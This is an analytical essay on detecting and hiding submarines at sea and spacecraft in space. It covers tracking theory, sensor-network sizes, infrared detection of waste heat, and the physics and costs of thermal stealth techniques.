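Some false contacts will line up by chance and form a *false track*, a plausible path that no submarine followed. *A linear algorithm for multi-target tracking in the context of possibility theory* (2018) simulates a single object moving along a line 20 metres long. An average of ten false detections per step was enough to make it likely that they would form consistent paths lasting several steps. Correct detections can also produce a false track if the program joins contacts from two different submarines. Stefanick warns that false tracks multiply quickly and look the same as real ones. An attacker who wants to destroy a whole fleet would have to fire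 at every track or risk missing a submarine.

More frequent looks, independent sensors and knowing how many targets there are all make tracking easier. Satellites can help establish the number of targets, since counting the submarines in port shows how many are at sea. The seeker can also combine raw data from many sensors before deciding whether anything is there. This method, known as track-before-detect, works better on weak signals and produces fewer false tracks. However, the sensors must send far more data than they would in brief contact reports, which is difficult under water.

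### When tracking fails

Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking algorithm can become unstable and lose its targets even with unlimited computing power, according to a 1988 analysis by Belkin, Schweiter and Wenocur that Stefanick cites. He adds that no general figure exists for this density, because it depends on the sensors, the environment and how the target behaves.

McCulloch and Nahum (2026), in *Bayesian Tracking of a Diffusing Target in Two and Three Dimensions*, study how well a perfect tracker could do. In their model, a target wanders at random over a grid, and at every step each cell reports "occupied" or "empty", often wrongly. The tracker is given the exact error rates and the rule for how the target moves, and it makes the best possible use of every report. In three dimensions, tracking still fails once the noise passes a critical level, and the tracker's estimate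 spreads over the entire grid.

In two dimensions, there is no such cutoff for a perfect tracker, but the typical position error ℓ, measured in cells, grows extremely fast as the signal weakens:

ℓ ≈ exp(16πD/Δ²)

D is the chance per step that the target moves in any one direction. Δ measures how strongly an "occupied" report indicates that the target is in that cell, and it is zero when the reports carry no information. Suppose the target moves in 15 percent of steps and an empty cell reports "occupied" half the time. The typical error is six or seven cells if the target's own cell reports "occupied" 73 percent of the time, but more than a thousand cells if that rate drops to 62 percent.

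An ocean is close to two-dimensional on the scale of a patrol area, so the 1988 result probably does not mean that every possible tracker must break down there at a sharp threshold. This makes little practical difference to the hider, because a track with an error as large as the patrol area is worthless. The model favors the seeker by assuming a sensor in every cell, but a real submarine does not move at random, and a seeker who learned its habits could do better than the formula suggests.

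Tracking, like single detection, has a limit that better software can approach but not pass without new data. This weakens the claim that better AI will be enough to expose hidden forces. As of early 2025, Stefanick found that published neural-network detectors still got worse as signals weakened, and that the most successful ones also drew on ocean physics. Later systems may be much better, but they face the same limit. AI would change the outcome more by choosing where to send the next sensor and making sensors cheaper to build and run than by analyzing existing data better.

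A tracker that gives its data too much weight creates a different danger. McCulloch and Nahum found that it can assign high confidence to a single wrong location, even in two dimensions, where a perfect tracker would have succeeded. An attacker relying on such a tracker might believe it had located the whole fleet and launch a strike that left much of it untouched. Decoys would add to the risk.

### How many sensors an ocean needs

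A seeker who could afford enough sensors to put one within range of every point would not need to search. Covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 32,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, or 3.2 million with a range of 1 kilometre.

The true numbers would be higher. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, and even the most efficient arrangement raises the totals to about 38,500 and 3.85 million. A passive sonar that gives only the direction of a sound needs a second sonar in range to locate the source, which roughly doubles the totals again. Sensors also wear out. If each lasted two years, the seeker would have to replace 53 a day in the longer-range network and about 5,300 a day in the shorter-range one, even with single coverage.

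Andrade Santos reports a similar estimate that covering all the world's oceans would take one million floating magnetic sensors, each with a range of 10 kilometres. That range is a prediction for the near future. Stefanick gives a range of about one kilometre for detecting a submarine's magnetic field, and at that range the same calculation gives more than 100 million sensors.

Geography can greatly reduce the number of sensors a seeker needs. If submarines have to pass through a strait, a line of sensors across it is enough, and halving the detection range doubles the number needed instead of quadrupling it. The Miyako Strait, between China's coastal seas and the Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide. Stefanick cites a Chinese study that estimated a large seabed array there would detect the broadband noise of a slow submarine at between 5 and 52 kilometres, depending on conditions. Spanning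 the strait would therefore take between 3 and 25 such arrays. They would detect a submarine passing through but not show where it went afterwards.

Moving sensors can leave limited gaps in coverage. *Phase transition for finite-speed detection among moving particles* (2013) proves that if randomly moving sensors are sparse enough, a target with a limited top speed has some chance of avoiding them forever. A real hider could choose the right path only by knowing where the sensors were going. Density also matters once the seeker has found something. *Effect of Swarm Density on Collective Tracking Performance* (2023) simulated 20 to 50 robots chasing a fast target that did not try to evade them, and found that sparse swarms could not keep track of it. Swarms about a hundred times denser tracked it almost perfectly, because new robots kept taking over from those the target had left behind.

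### Trailing in relays

The seeker could use the same principle at sea by having underwater drones trail each submarine in turn, but drones carry little energy, which limits how long they can follow. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study of a large drone with an improved power source. The drone could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, enough to follow a slow submarine for about 12 days, but only 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, enough to follow a faster one for little more than a day. A drone using passive sonar may also need to move faster than its target, because it has to manoeuvre to work out the target's distance from a series of direction measurements.

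The drone must call a replacement before its energy runs out, and no one can know in advance where the submarine will be by then. Stefanick assumes that the drone can signal over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous because a signal that loud would probably alert the submarine. He therefore estimates that keeping a drone waiting every 10 kilometres across 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

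The estimate depends heavily on that communication range. Even with a range of 10 kilometres, a more efficient layout would need only about 38,500 drones. If each drone could also detect a submarine at that distance, the seeker would not need a relay, because some drone would always be within range.

A drone that could radio from the surface might summon a replacement from 100 kilometres away, and a few hundred waiting drones would then cover the area. But the replacements would have to be fast enough to catch up, and the messages might reveal the operation. Stefanick's figure is therefore better evidence against relays that rely on underwater sound than against relays in general.

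Aircraft are faster but need bases and safe airspace. Andrade Santos cites an estimate that continuously tracking one submarine through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom would take 12 to 14 patrol aircraft at full readiness, even if no one interfered with them.

### When the searchers are hunted too

Besides moving, the hider can place sensors in waters it controls to detect the seeker's vehicles. The longer the seeker's attack submarine searches there, the more likely it is to pass one of these sensors. Koopman's formula applies both to the submarine's search for the hider and to the hider's search for the submarine.

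Suppose the hider's sensors find the searcher at an average rate of a times per hour, and the searcher finds the missile submarine at a rate of b. The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp[−(a + b)t]. Multiplying this by a and adding up over all times gives the probability that the searcher is found first:

a/(a + b)

Stefanick states this rule in terms of probabilities, but it holds exactly for rates.

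A defender needs few sensors to win this race. One of Stefanick's searchers sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. A fixed sensor that can detect the searcher at 5 kilometres has a sweep width of 10 kilometres, and because the searcher approaches at 10 kilometres an hour, the sensor in effect sweeps 100 square kilometres an hour. Two such sensors give the defender an even chance of finding the searcher first, and 18 raise it to 90 percent, although those 18 together cover less than a quarter of one percent of a 600,000-square-kilometre patrol region.

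Even after a vehicle has begun trailing it, a missile submarine can deliberately pass a friendly sensor to bring that vehicle within the sensor's range. Cold War analysts called this *delousing*. According to Stefanick, the CIA judged that the Soviet Navy probably considered trailing Western missile submarines unworkable, partly because it expected those submarines to be deloused.

The formula does not account for the consequences of being found. Losing a crewed attack submarine is serious, while a seeker with thousands of cheap drones might accept losing most of them. The formula's advantage to the hider also disappears in distant waters where the hider has no sensors, and the submarine must then rely on having more room.

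### Searching from one place in space

In space, a seeker can search a large volume without spreading sensors through it, because empty space hardly absorbs light and a telescope in one place can look in every direction. The whole sky covers about 41,000 square degrees. A telescope that views 10 square degrees at a time and spends 30 seconds on each view could cover all of it except the part near the Sun in about 34 hours. Ten such telescopes could do it in under four hours.

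Better sensitivity also helps more in space than at sea. A telescope four times as sensitive can detect an object twice as far away, so it searches eight times the volume. A single image gives only an object's direction, but a second telescope far from the first can supply the distance.

Keeping track of a spacecraft is easier as well, as long as it coasts. Gravity determines its path, so its area of uncertainty grows only because of error in the measured speed. An error of one metre per second adds about 86 kilometres a day, which from 150 million kilometres away is roughly a tenth of an arcsecond, far less than the width of the telescope's view. A submarine can change course with little signal, but a spacecraft has to fire an engine or push against sunlight. The random wanderer in McCulloch and Nahum's three-dimensional model therefore poorly represents a coasting spacecraft. Such a craft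 can still escape notice if it is too faint for the telescope to detect.

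## Why waste heat makes a working spacecraft visible

A coasting spacecraft stays hidden only if it is too faint for the seeker's telescopes. Many science-fiction writers and game designers hold that no working craft can be that faint, which they sum up as "there ain't no stealth in space". They reason that every working machine turns energy into heat, and that in a vacuum this heat can leave only as radiation or in matter that the craft throws away. They add that the radiation stands out because the sky behind the craft is cold, and that nothing in empty space blocks the view.

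### How well the premises hold

Because energy is conserved, a working spacecraft has to shed its waste heat as well as the heat it absorbs from sunlight. Even a satellite with no power source of its own settles at about 270 kelvin (−3 °C) near the Earth. Hafemeister (1989) calculates in *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space* that each square metre of surface at that temperature radiates about 300 watts.

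A submarine passes its heat to the water, but a spacecraft has no air or water around it to take the heat. It can shed some heat in its engine exhaust or by boiling off a coolant, but only until the propellant or coolant it carries runs out. It must radiate the rest from its surface, mostly from panels called radiators.

Between the planets, sunlight warms a thin cloud of dust, which glows at the same infrared wavelengths as a warm spacecraft. This makes the sky brighter there than far from any star, where space is only about 3 degrees above absolute zero. According to *Reliability of Zodiacal Background Models at Small Solar Elongations* (2026), the dust's glow generally outshines the galaxy's dust and all other galaxies by orders of magnitude at the wavelengths asteroid hunters use. It is the main limit on how faint an object they can find.

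The view is clear except near the Sun. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) describes NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope NASA is building to find asteroids. It cannot safely point within 45 degrees of the Sun, which rules out about 15 percent of the sky. A second telescope elsewhere in the Solar System could watch most of that region.

### Two laws of heat radiation

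The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power P that a warm surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

A is the surface area, T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, and is close to 1 for practical radiators. Because the radiated power is proportional to T⁴, a radiator at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area to shed the same heat.

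Wien's law gives the wavelength at which the radiation is strongest:

λ = 2,898/T micrometres

A surface at 300 K radiates most strongly at 9.7 micrometres, and one at 800 K at 3.6 micrometres. Cooling a craft's radiators shifts their radiation to longer wavelengths and requires them to be larger, but the craft must still shed the same amount of heat.

Designers usually want small radiators, so they run them hot. The SP-100, a space reactor the United States planned in the 1980s, would have shed 2.4 megawatts of heat through about 90 square metres of radiator at 800 K.

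### A one-megawatt craft

Suppose that a craft sheds one megawatt at 300 K. Each square metre radiates 459 watts, so the craft needs about 2,200 square metres of radiating surface, or a two-sided panel 33 metres square. If it radiates equally in all directions, the power that reaches each square metre at a distance R is

F = P/(4πR²)

At one *astronomical unit* (AU), the average distance between the Earth and the Sun, this is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square metre.

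The seeker has a telescope in space with a mirror one metre across. The telescope must be cold, because a warm one would glow at the wavelengths it observes. NEO Surveyor's optics, for example, have to stay below 57 K and its main detectors below 40 K. About 23 percent of the hider's radiation falls between 6 and 10 micrometres, the band in which NEO Surveyor does most of its searching. The mirror collects about 26 photons a second in this band. If half of them register, the seeker counts 13 a second.

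The dust supplies far more light. Mainzer and colleagues estimate its brightness in this band at between 1,700 and 22,000 nanowatts per square metre per steradian (a unit of solid angle), depending on the direction. At a brightness of 5,000 in those units, the telescope counts about 7,000 dust photons a second in the small spot covered by the craft's blurred image.

The craft therefore adds only about 0.2 percent to the glow, but detection depends on how its signal compares with the glow's random fluctuation. After t seconds, the telescope has counted 13t photons from the craft, while the dust count fluctuates by about √(7,000t). The signal reaches five times the fluctuation, a common standard in astronomy, after about 17 minutes. This takes about 6 minutes in the darkest directions and about 76 in the brightest.

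### Searching the whole sky

A seeker who does not know where to look needs a stricter standard for detection. The telescope's blur spot is about 1.7 arcseconds wide, so the sky contains about 200 billion such spots. Checking that many places is within reason. *Optimized Observation Sequencing in Low-Earth Orbit with the SPHEREx Survey Planning Software* (2025) reports 14.14 billion pixels, each larger than the blur spot, in the all-sky map that NASA's SPHEREx telescope is now making.

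With a detection threshold of five standard deviations, chance alone would produce about 56,000 false alarms in each search of the sky. At six there would be about 200, and at seven about one in every four searches. With the threshold at seven, the seeker needs an average signal of nine standard deviations, two above the threshold, to miss no more than 2.3 percent of craft. That takes 56 minutes per view.

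If each view covers 10 square degrees, covering the whole sky takes about 4,100 views. One telescope would need 160 days to do this, long enough for the craft to cross much of the inner Solar System. A thousand telescopes would need a little under four hours.

The craft's motion makes the search somewhat harder. In 56 minutes, a craft moving at 30 kilometres a second across the line of sight would cross about 84 blur spots, spreading its light too thinly to notice. The seeker can instead take many short exposures and shift them to follow a possible path before adding them up. Covering every direction and every speed up to 30 kilometres a second takes about 22,000 shifts, and each one adds chances of a false alarm. But large fluctuations are so rare that raising the threshold from 7 to about 8.3 standard deviations offsets the added chances. Each view then takes about 75 minutes, and a thousand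 telescopes need about five hours for the search.

Asteroids, as well as chance, can cause false alarms. One about 30 metres across, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, also gives off about a megawatt, and asteroids near the Earth are typically at 200 to 300 K. Mainzer and colleagues expect NEO Surveyor to discover 200,000 to 300,000 of these near-Earth asteroids, some as small as 10 metres. The seeker would have to catalogue them in advance or follow each new one long enough to identify it.

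### What existing telescopes could see

This calculation assumes that the telescope loses half of the photons but is otherwise perfect. Real telescopes are designed to allow for other imperfections. For a telescope with NEO Surveyor's mirror size and exposure time, the same method predicts a sensitivity three to five times better than the mission requires. If the one-metre telescopes fell short of their predicted sensitivity by the same factor, a thousand of them would take about two to five days to search the sky, because the search time grows with the square of that factor.

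SPHEREx is the most recent telescope to cover the whole sky in the infrared. It has a 20-centimetre mirror and observes at 0.75 to 5 micrometres. *Line-Intensity Mapping* (2026) reports that it launched in March 2025 and finished the first of four planned surveys that December. *The Redshifts from 122 Bands* (2025) gives its expected sensitivity. NEO Surveyor, with a 50-centimetre mirror, was still under construction when NASA (2026) described work on its sunshade in October. Mainzer and colleagues give September 2027 as the launch date.

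The table shows how far away each telescope could detect three kinds of craft when pointed at them. The range of figures for NEO Surveyor runs from the brightest to the darkest dust. For SPHEREx, the lower figure applies if the published sensitivity requires combining all four surveys, which astronomers could not do for a moving craft. A detection must reach nine standard deviations for the ideal telescope and five for the other two.

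| Craft | Ideal 1 m telescope, 56 minutes | NEO Surveyor as required, 3 minutes | SPHEREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: 5 kilowatts at 300 K | 11 million km | 1.3–2.1 million km | 0.3–0.4 million km |
| Working: 1 megawatt at 300 K | 150 million km | 18–29 million km | 4–6 million km |
| Engine running: 300 megawatts at 1,000 K | 2,200 million km | 270–440 million km | 430–610 million km |

An asteroid search would thus probably miss the one-megawatt craft at one AU, where it is 27 to 67 times too faint for NEO Surveyor. But SPHEREx, which has the smallest mirror of the three, could already record the running engine from about 3 to 4 AU away, because hot radiators shine at the short wavelengths SPHEREx observes.

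The idle craft is the hardest to find. At one AU, the ideal telescope would have to observe it continuously for more than four years. A swarm of telescopes could still find it from closer range, but each would cover a much smaller volume. An idle craft that sheds only 5 kilowatts must also be small or reflective, because near the Earth each square metre of dark hull facing the Sun absorbs more than a kilowatt.

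The cost of so many telescopes is hard to estimate. *Concepts for future missions to search for technosignatures* (2021) puts the price of Herschel, a European infrared telescope with a 3.5-metre mirror, at about $1 billion. If each one-metre telescope cost a tenth as much, a thousand would cost $100 billion. Mass production, or factories in space, could make them much cheaper.

### Claims about engines

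A popular estimate from ToughSF, a blog about realistic science fiction, is that a telescope could see a one-gigawatt engine from 32.5 AU, farther than Neptune. The estimate is for an engine that is 70 percent efficient and so gives off 300 megawatts of waste heat. The stated sensitivity is 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre, but with that value the blog's formula gives only about 10 AU. The published range requires a sensitivity ten times better. A second formula in the same post gives 721 million kilometres, or about 5 AU, for the same waste heat.

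The ideal telescope's range of 2,200 million kilometres, or about 15 AU, falls between these figures. It could reach 32.5 AU by observing one spot for about 21 hours. The popular claim is therefore reasonable for a telescope already pointing at the engine, but not for a quick search of the whole sky.

A 2018 post on the same blog, *permanent and perfect stealth in space*, rejected the blog's earlier method because it ignored background light. The new method counts a craft as detectable only if it is at least ten times brighter than the background in the telescope's view. This would cut the detection range for the one-megawatt craft in the worked example from 150 million kilometres to about 2 million. Much of the dispute about stealth therefore depends on whether the tenfold brightness rule is right.

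The seeker can subtract the dust's glow without removing the craft, because the dust glows just as brightly next to the craft as behind it and can be measured there. The blog bases its rule on the concern that subtracting the background might remove the craft too. Hafemeister describes Air Force telescopes on Maui that alternate between a target and the neighbouring sky, and can pick out a signal a millionth as strong as the background. Subtraction leaves only the background's random fluctuations, which the worked example already includes.

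The blog also makes an error in the other direction. It uses a background from a chart that leaves out interplanetary dust, even for a target at body temperature. The dust is at least 170 times brighter than the chart's background in NEO Surveyor's main band.

A patchy background is harder to subtract than a smooth one. Some astronomers hoped that the infrared satellite IRAS, which flew in the 1980s, would reveal the waste heat of alien civilisations. *Concepts for future missions to search for technosignatures* describes how wispy dust clouds in the galaxy, combined with the telescope's low resolution, made it much less sensitive to such sources than simple estimates had suggested. A seeker looking for spacecraft can remove most of this structure by comparing two images taken hours apart, because the craft moves relative to the clouds and stars.

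Other objections concern the timing of the search. In *James S.A. Corey's answer to There Aint No Stealth In Space* (2016), a discussion on a science-fiction forum, Mikkel Haaheim considers the claim that a telescope could scan the whole sky in four hours. He replies that a craft that fires its engine for 20 minutes at a time has only one chance in 12 of being seen during each burn. This is correct for a single scanner, but the chance of escaping notice throughout eight burns is only about half.

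It fails against a larger network. Another participant points out that a hundred times as much equipment would cut the scan to 144 seconds. The physics supports this, because an engine giving off 300 megawatts at one AU is so bright that the ideal telescope needs only a fraction of a second per view. Scan speed then depends on how fast the telescopes can turn. A thousand of them, with four or five views each, could cover the sky every minute or two and would see a 20-minute burn many times. Once the engine stops, the seeker can predict where the craft will coast.

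Haaheim also objects that each pixel of such a scan would cover 1,225 square kilometres at one AU, too coarse to show the size of an exhaust plume. The camera he describes, with 350 megapixels for 100 square degrees, would have even coarser pixels, about 1,400 kilometres wide and covering nearly 2 million square kilometres each. The image would not show the plume's shape, but a telescope can detect a point of light without resolving it, as it does with a star, and a series of such points from two telescopes gives the craft's path.

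Militaries already detect rocket engines this way from much closer. Hafemeister reports that American satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 40,000 kilometres away, could locate the 100-megawatt plumes of missile boosters against the warm Earth. A study group of the American Physical Society estimated that a two-megawatt upper stage would also be detectable. Hot molecules in the exhaust make detection easier because they radiate strongly at a few wavelengths between 2.5 and 4.5 micrometres. An electric engine would lack this chemical signature but would still have to shed the waste heat from its power supply.

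### Reactors in orbit

The Soviet Union used small reactors in space to power RORSATs, radar satellites that tracked ships at sea. Each reactor shed up to about 100 kilowatts of heat at around 850 K. Hafemeister, who was studying how to verify a ban on such reactors, reports that the Maui station routinely detected and identified them in low orbit.

He also calculates that the station could have detected the SP-100 at 700,000 kilometres, almost twice the distance to the Moon, with a one-second exposure. That figure assumes a signal only as strong as the noise, which is enough to check on a satellite in a known position but would produce too many false alarms in a blind search. If the signal must be nine times as strong as the noise, the range falls to about 230,000 kilometres. But the station looked through a warm, glowing atmosphere, and the ideal telescope in space would be roughly 10,000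 times as sensitive with the same exposure.

Hafemeister estimates that 20 hours after the SP-100 reactor is turned off, its heat output would drop from 2.4 megawatts to 27 kilowatts and its radiators would cool to 270 K. The station could still detect it out to about 100,000 kilometres in the 8-to-13-micrometre band, but only out to 6,400 kilometres in the 3-to-4-micrometre band. Its heat would no longer distinguish it from an ordinary satellite.

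A running reactor emits gamma rays as well. In *Detection of Space Reactors by their Gamma-ray and Positron Emissions*, Primack, Pinto and Prilutsky (1989) report that NASA's Solar Maximum Mission, a satellite launched in 1980 to study the Sun, detected almost every RORSAT that operated after that launch. Some of the gamma rays reached it directly. Others struck the RORSAT's hull and produced positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, which escaped and spread along the Earth's magnetic field. When the Solar Maximum Mission flew through a cloud of these positrons, they annihilated with electrons in its skin, and the resulting gamma rays set off its detector.

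The satellite recorded about five such clouds a month from 1980 to 1986. In 1987 and 1988 the number jumped to about 250 a month, after the Soviet Union put two more powerful reactors into higher orbits, where positrons apparently survived longer. The signals interfered with the instrument's observations about 5 percent of the time. In April 1988, a gamma-ray telescope on a balloon detected four Soviet reactors during one brief flight.

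These detections are strong evidence that a reactor is hard to hide from nearby instruments, since the Solar Maximum Mission was not looking for one. This evidence does not extend to interplanetary distances. Positrons collect around the Earth only because its magnetic field traps them. Primack and colleagues calculate that COMPTEL, a gamma-ray telescope then awaiting launch, could detect an unshielded SP-100 reactor at 8,000 kilometres in about 100 seconds, and that several tonnes of shielding would reduce that distance to 650 kilometres. The shielding turns the gamma rays' energy into heat, which the craft must also radiate.

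## Ways to conceal heat in space and what each costs

A spacecraft has to shed its heat, but its designer has some choice over where the heat goes, when it leaves and at which wavelengths. The designer can also build a craft that produces almost no heat of its own.

### Radiating in one direction

The simplest method is to turn flat radiators edge-on to the seeker. A thin panel shows only 1.7 percent of its area to a seeker one degree outside its plane, and 17 percent at ten degrees. ToughSF calculates that this works very well at small angles and hardly at all at large ones. A panel can be edge-on to several telescopes at once only if they all lie in its plane.

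To hide from telescopes in most directions, the craft has to confine its heat to a cone. A black surface of area A and temperature T radiates σT⁴/π watts per square metre per steradian. Viewed at an angle φ from the perpendicular, it looks smaller by a factor of cos φ, so it sends less power that way. If it radiates only within an angle θ of the perpendicular, the total power is

P = (σT⁴A/π) ∫₀^θ cos φ × 2π sin φ dφ = σT⁴A sin²θ

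At 90 degrees, this is the ordinary Stefan–Boltzmann law. At 10 degrees, sin²θ is 0.03, so the craft needs about 33 times the area to shed the same heat at the same temperature. The one-megawatt craft at 300 K would need 72,000 square metres facing one way, a square about 270 metres on a side. At 800 K it would need only about 1,400 square metres, but its machinery would have to run that hot.

Mirrors and lenses conserve *étendue*, roughly a beam's area multiplied by the solid angle it fills. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Photon-Multiplier Luminescent Solar Concentrators* (2022) explains, squeezing a beam into a smaller area therefore spreads it over a wider range of directions, and narrowing that range requires a larger area. *Heat meets light on the nanoscale* (2016) describes two ways to make an emitter directional, either by placing it in a reflective cavity with a narrow-angle opening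 or by covering it with a filter that transmits only a narrow range of angles. *Directional thermal emission and display using pixelated non-imaging micro-optics* describes a thin surface of microscopic reflectors that confines heat radiation in a similar way. A laser beam would be narrower still, but the second law of thermodynamics forbids turning all of a craft's waste heat into laser light.

The seeker can respond by putting a telescope in the cone. A 10-degree cone covers 0.76 percent of the sky, so out of a thousand telescopes in random directions from the craft, seven or eight would be inside it on average. The craft would look about 130 times brighter to them than if it radiated evenly in all directions, so the ideal one-metre telescope could detect it at about 1,700 million kilometres instead of 150 million.

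A hider who knows where the telescopes are can aim the cone between them, for example out of the plane in which the planets orbit. But telescopes can be hard to find too, since they have to be cold and use little power. In a reply to a reader, ToughSF expects that in practice a sensor will be in the cone. The rest of the craft must also leak almost no heat. If 1 percent of the megawatt leaks out evenly in all directions at 300 K, the ideal telescope can detect it from 15 million kilometres away.

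### Cold shrouds

A cold shell around a warm craft can hide its heat from observers in the directions the shell covers. A surface at 20 K radiates about 50,000 times less per square metre than one at 300 K. Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* describes a study which found that covering a nuclear warhead with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen would defeat the missile defence the United States was planning around 2000. A warhead on a long-range missile needs its shroud for only about half an hour.

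A craft that has to stay cold for months needs a refrigerator. To remove heat Q from a shell at temperature T_c and release it at a higher temperature T_h, even a perfect refrigerator needs work

W = Q(T_h − T_c)/T_c

An ideal refrigerator that cools a shell to 20 K and rejects heat through a radiator at 300 K uses 14 watts of work for every watt of heat it removes, so the radiator must shed 15 watts. If the shell is at 3 K, the radiator must shed 100 watts. Refrigeration therefore increases the craft's total heat output, and the hider must still send that heat where the seeker is not looking.

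Sunlight makes the problem much worse. Near the Earth, each square metre of black shell facing the Sun absorbs about 1.4 kilowatts, and keeping it at 20 K would take at least 19 kilowatts of refrigeration power. A mirrored shell absorbs only a few percent of the sunlight but reflects the rest, perhaps toward a telescope. A sunshield can keep the parts behind it cold without refrigeration, as on infrared telescopes, but the shield itself is warm, and a seeker can look for it with outward-pointing telescopes closer to the Sun.

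A cold hull shows up as a dark spot against a warm planet. ToughSF's *The Hydrogen Steamer Stealth Spaceship* (2016) concedes in an author's comment that a ship in orbit would have to warm its hull to match the planet behind it, which would make it stand out to a telescope that views it against empty sky.

### Boiling away stored coolant

Instead of radiating heat, a craft can use it to boil a cold liquid and then vent the gas. The table shows how many kilograms of liquid are needed to absorb one kilowatt for a year, based on ToughSF's figures for the heat each kilogram absorbs.

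| Coolant | Heat absorbed per kilogram | Coolant needed for 1 kW for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, boiled at about 2 K | 0.02 megajoules | 1,500 tonnes |
| Hydrogen, boiled at about 20 K | 0.45 megajoules | 70 tonnes |
| Hydrogen, also warmed to 300 K | 3.9 megajoules | 8 tonnes |
| Hydrogen, also heated to 3,000 K | 60 megajoules | 0.5 tonnes |

Warming the gas before venting it saves a lot of hydrogen, but the gas can absorb heat only from something hotter than itself. Removing a kilowatt of heat from a 300 K cabin can therefore take as little as 8 tonnes of hydrogen a year, while removing a kilowatt of sunlight absorbed by a 20 K hull takes 70 tonnes. Near the Earth, each square metre of black hull facing the Sun would boil off nearly 100 tonnes a year.

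Even storing the coolant is difficult. *Cryogenic Propellant Thermal-Fluid Management for Chemical and Nuclear Spacecraft Propulsion* (Chung, 2026) lists heat leaking in from outside and the resulting boil-off among the basic limits on keeping liquid hydrogen in space. NASA is developing two-stage refrigerators to stop the boil-off (Belcher, Giddens and colleagues, *Hardware Characterization and Test Planning*), but their own heat would again need a radiator.

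The Hydrogen Steamer is a ToughSF design meant to avoid these drawbacks. It is a black needle 3 metres wide and 2.4 kilometres long that carries 1,000 tonnes of payload and about 1,150 tonnes of hydrogen. It keeps its nose toward the Sun, so only 7 square metres receive direct sunlight. That light heats hydrogen in a furnace to 3,000 K to drive the engine. A very wide nozzle then lets the exhaust expand until it cools to about 20 K. The blog calculates that the hydrogen could last 161 years. Even with a lens 100 metres wide to collect more sunlight, the ship's average acceleration is only about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity.

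The 161-year figure holds only if almost no heat reaches the hull by another route, which would not be true near a planet. In geostationary orbit, the Earth's infrared glow delivers about 5.5 watts per square metre. The needle's long side would absorb about 25 kilowatts, averaged over an orbit. Keeping the hull at 20 K would then use up all the hydrogen in about eight months.

The blog's older detection method, which ignored background light, gave a range of 332,000 kilometres for a single square metre of hull at 21 K. The 2018 post corrected this and gives only 21,000 kilometres for the whole ship seen from the side by a two-metre telescope, but that figure depends on the tenfold brightness rule. With background subtraction and a 56-minute exposure, an ideal telescope of the same size could detect the ship from the side at roughly 10 million kilometres, even if the far-infrared sky is ten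 times brighter than the blog assumes. From directly behind, where the ship shows only 7 square metres, the range would be about 300,000 kilometres.

The same post describes a successor 10 metres wide and 160 metres long. Coolant makes up 1,288 of its 1,548 tonnes, but near the Earth the nose absorbs 107 kilowatts of sunlight, so the helium lasts 2 days and the hydrogen 20. For longer periods the ship would deploy 74 million square metres of fine wire, which would radiate heat at 15 K without using coolant.

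This radiator would not work as described, because wire at 15 K has to stay out of the sunlight. The ship's full shadow is a cone about a kilometre long with an outer surface of some 17,000 square metres. The wire's heat must leave through that surface, and at 15 K no more than about 50 watts can pass through it, however much wire the cone contains. A larger sunshield would cast a larger shadow but would also absorb more sunlight.

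### Choosing the wavelength

A surface can also radiate strongly at some wavelengths and weakly at others. *Space-to-ground infrared camouflage with radiative heat dissipation* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coating, built at Zhejiang University, that uses this to hide satellites from ground telescopes. Its six layers are about 4 micrometres thick in total. At 3–5 and 8–13 micrometres, where the atmosphere is fairly transparent, the coating emits only 13 to 14 percent as much as a perfect radiator. At 13–25 micrometres it emits 80 percent as much, but the atmosphere absorbs much of that radiation before it reaches the ground. The coating also absorbs most of the sunlight around 1.7 and 2.2 micrometres, two other bands that ground telescopes use.

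The researchers attached a sample to a model satellite outdoors and photographed it against the sky. In the 8–13 micrometre band, the sample appeared to be at 21.0 °C, almost the same as the sky's 20.6 °C, while parts of the model appeared as warm as 45.5 °C. In a vacuum chamber with a ceiling cooled by liquid nitrogen, they supplied 1,200 watts of heat per square metre. The coating settled at 81 °C and a nickel reference at 121 °C, so the coating gets rid of heat better than bare metal.

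Hiding heat this way requires a larger radiating surface. In the bands the atmosphere blocks, the coating releases 152 watts per square metre at 300 K, about a third of what a perfect radiator would release over all wavelengths. In a simulation of a satellite 2 metres across that consumes one kilowatt, the coating cut the signal at the ground by only 4 to 8 dB, a factor of 2.5 to 6. A telescope limited by background light could make up for the weaker signal by observing 6 to 34 times as long.

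A space telescope with detectors for 13–25 micrometres could see the heat that the coating emits in that band, because space has no atmosphere to absorb it. IRAS observed at 12 and 25 micrometres in the 1980s. Interplanetary dust glows brightly in this band, which helps the hider a little. But a craft that emitted its whole megawatt in this band would be roughly as easy for the ideal telescope to find as an ordinary craft at 300 K, because the heat would be concentrated in a narrower range of wavelengths.

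### Objects that do nothing

An inert object generates no waste heat, so it only has to radiate the energy it absorbs from sunlight, which decreases with its size. A ball one metre across with a nearly perfect black coating absorbs about 1.1 kilowatts at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Without a heater, it settles at about 5 °C, which is mild enough for electronics. In 56 minutes, the ideal telescope could detect it within about 4.5 million kilometres, compared with 150 million for the one-megawatt craft. The volume of space in which the telescope could detect the ball is therefore about 37,000 times smaller. It could detect a ball 10 centimetres across only within about 450,000 kilometres.

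A shiny surface would keep the ball cooler but make it easier to find. A mirrored ball scatters sunlight in every direction, and the same telescope could detect it in visible light at roughly 25 million kilometres. A flat mirror is much better for the hider because it reflects sunlight into a beam half a degree wide, which covers about 1/185,000 of the sky. A dormant weapon could sit in the shade of such a mirror and become very cold without refrigeration, since it has almost no internal heat to remove. The mirror would have to stay flat and steady, or the beam would cover more of the sky.

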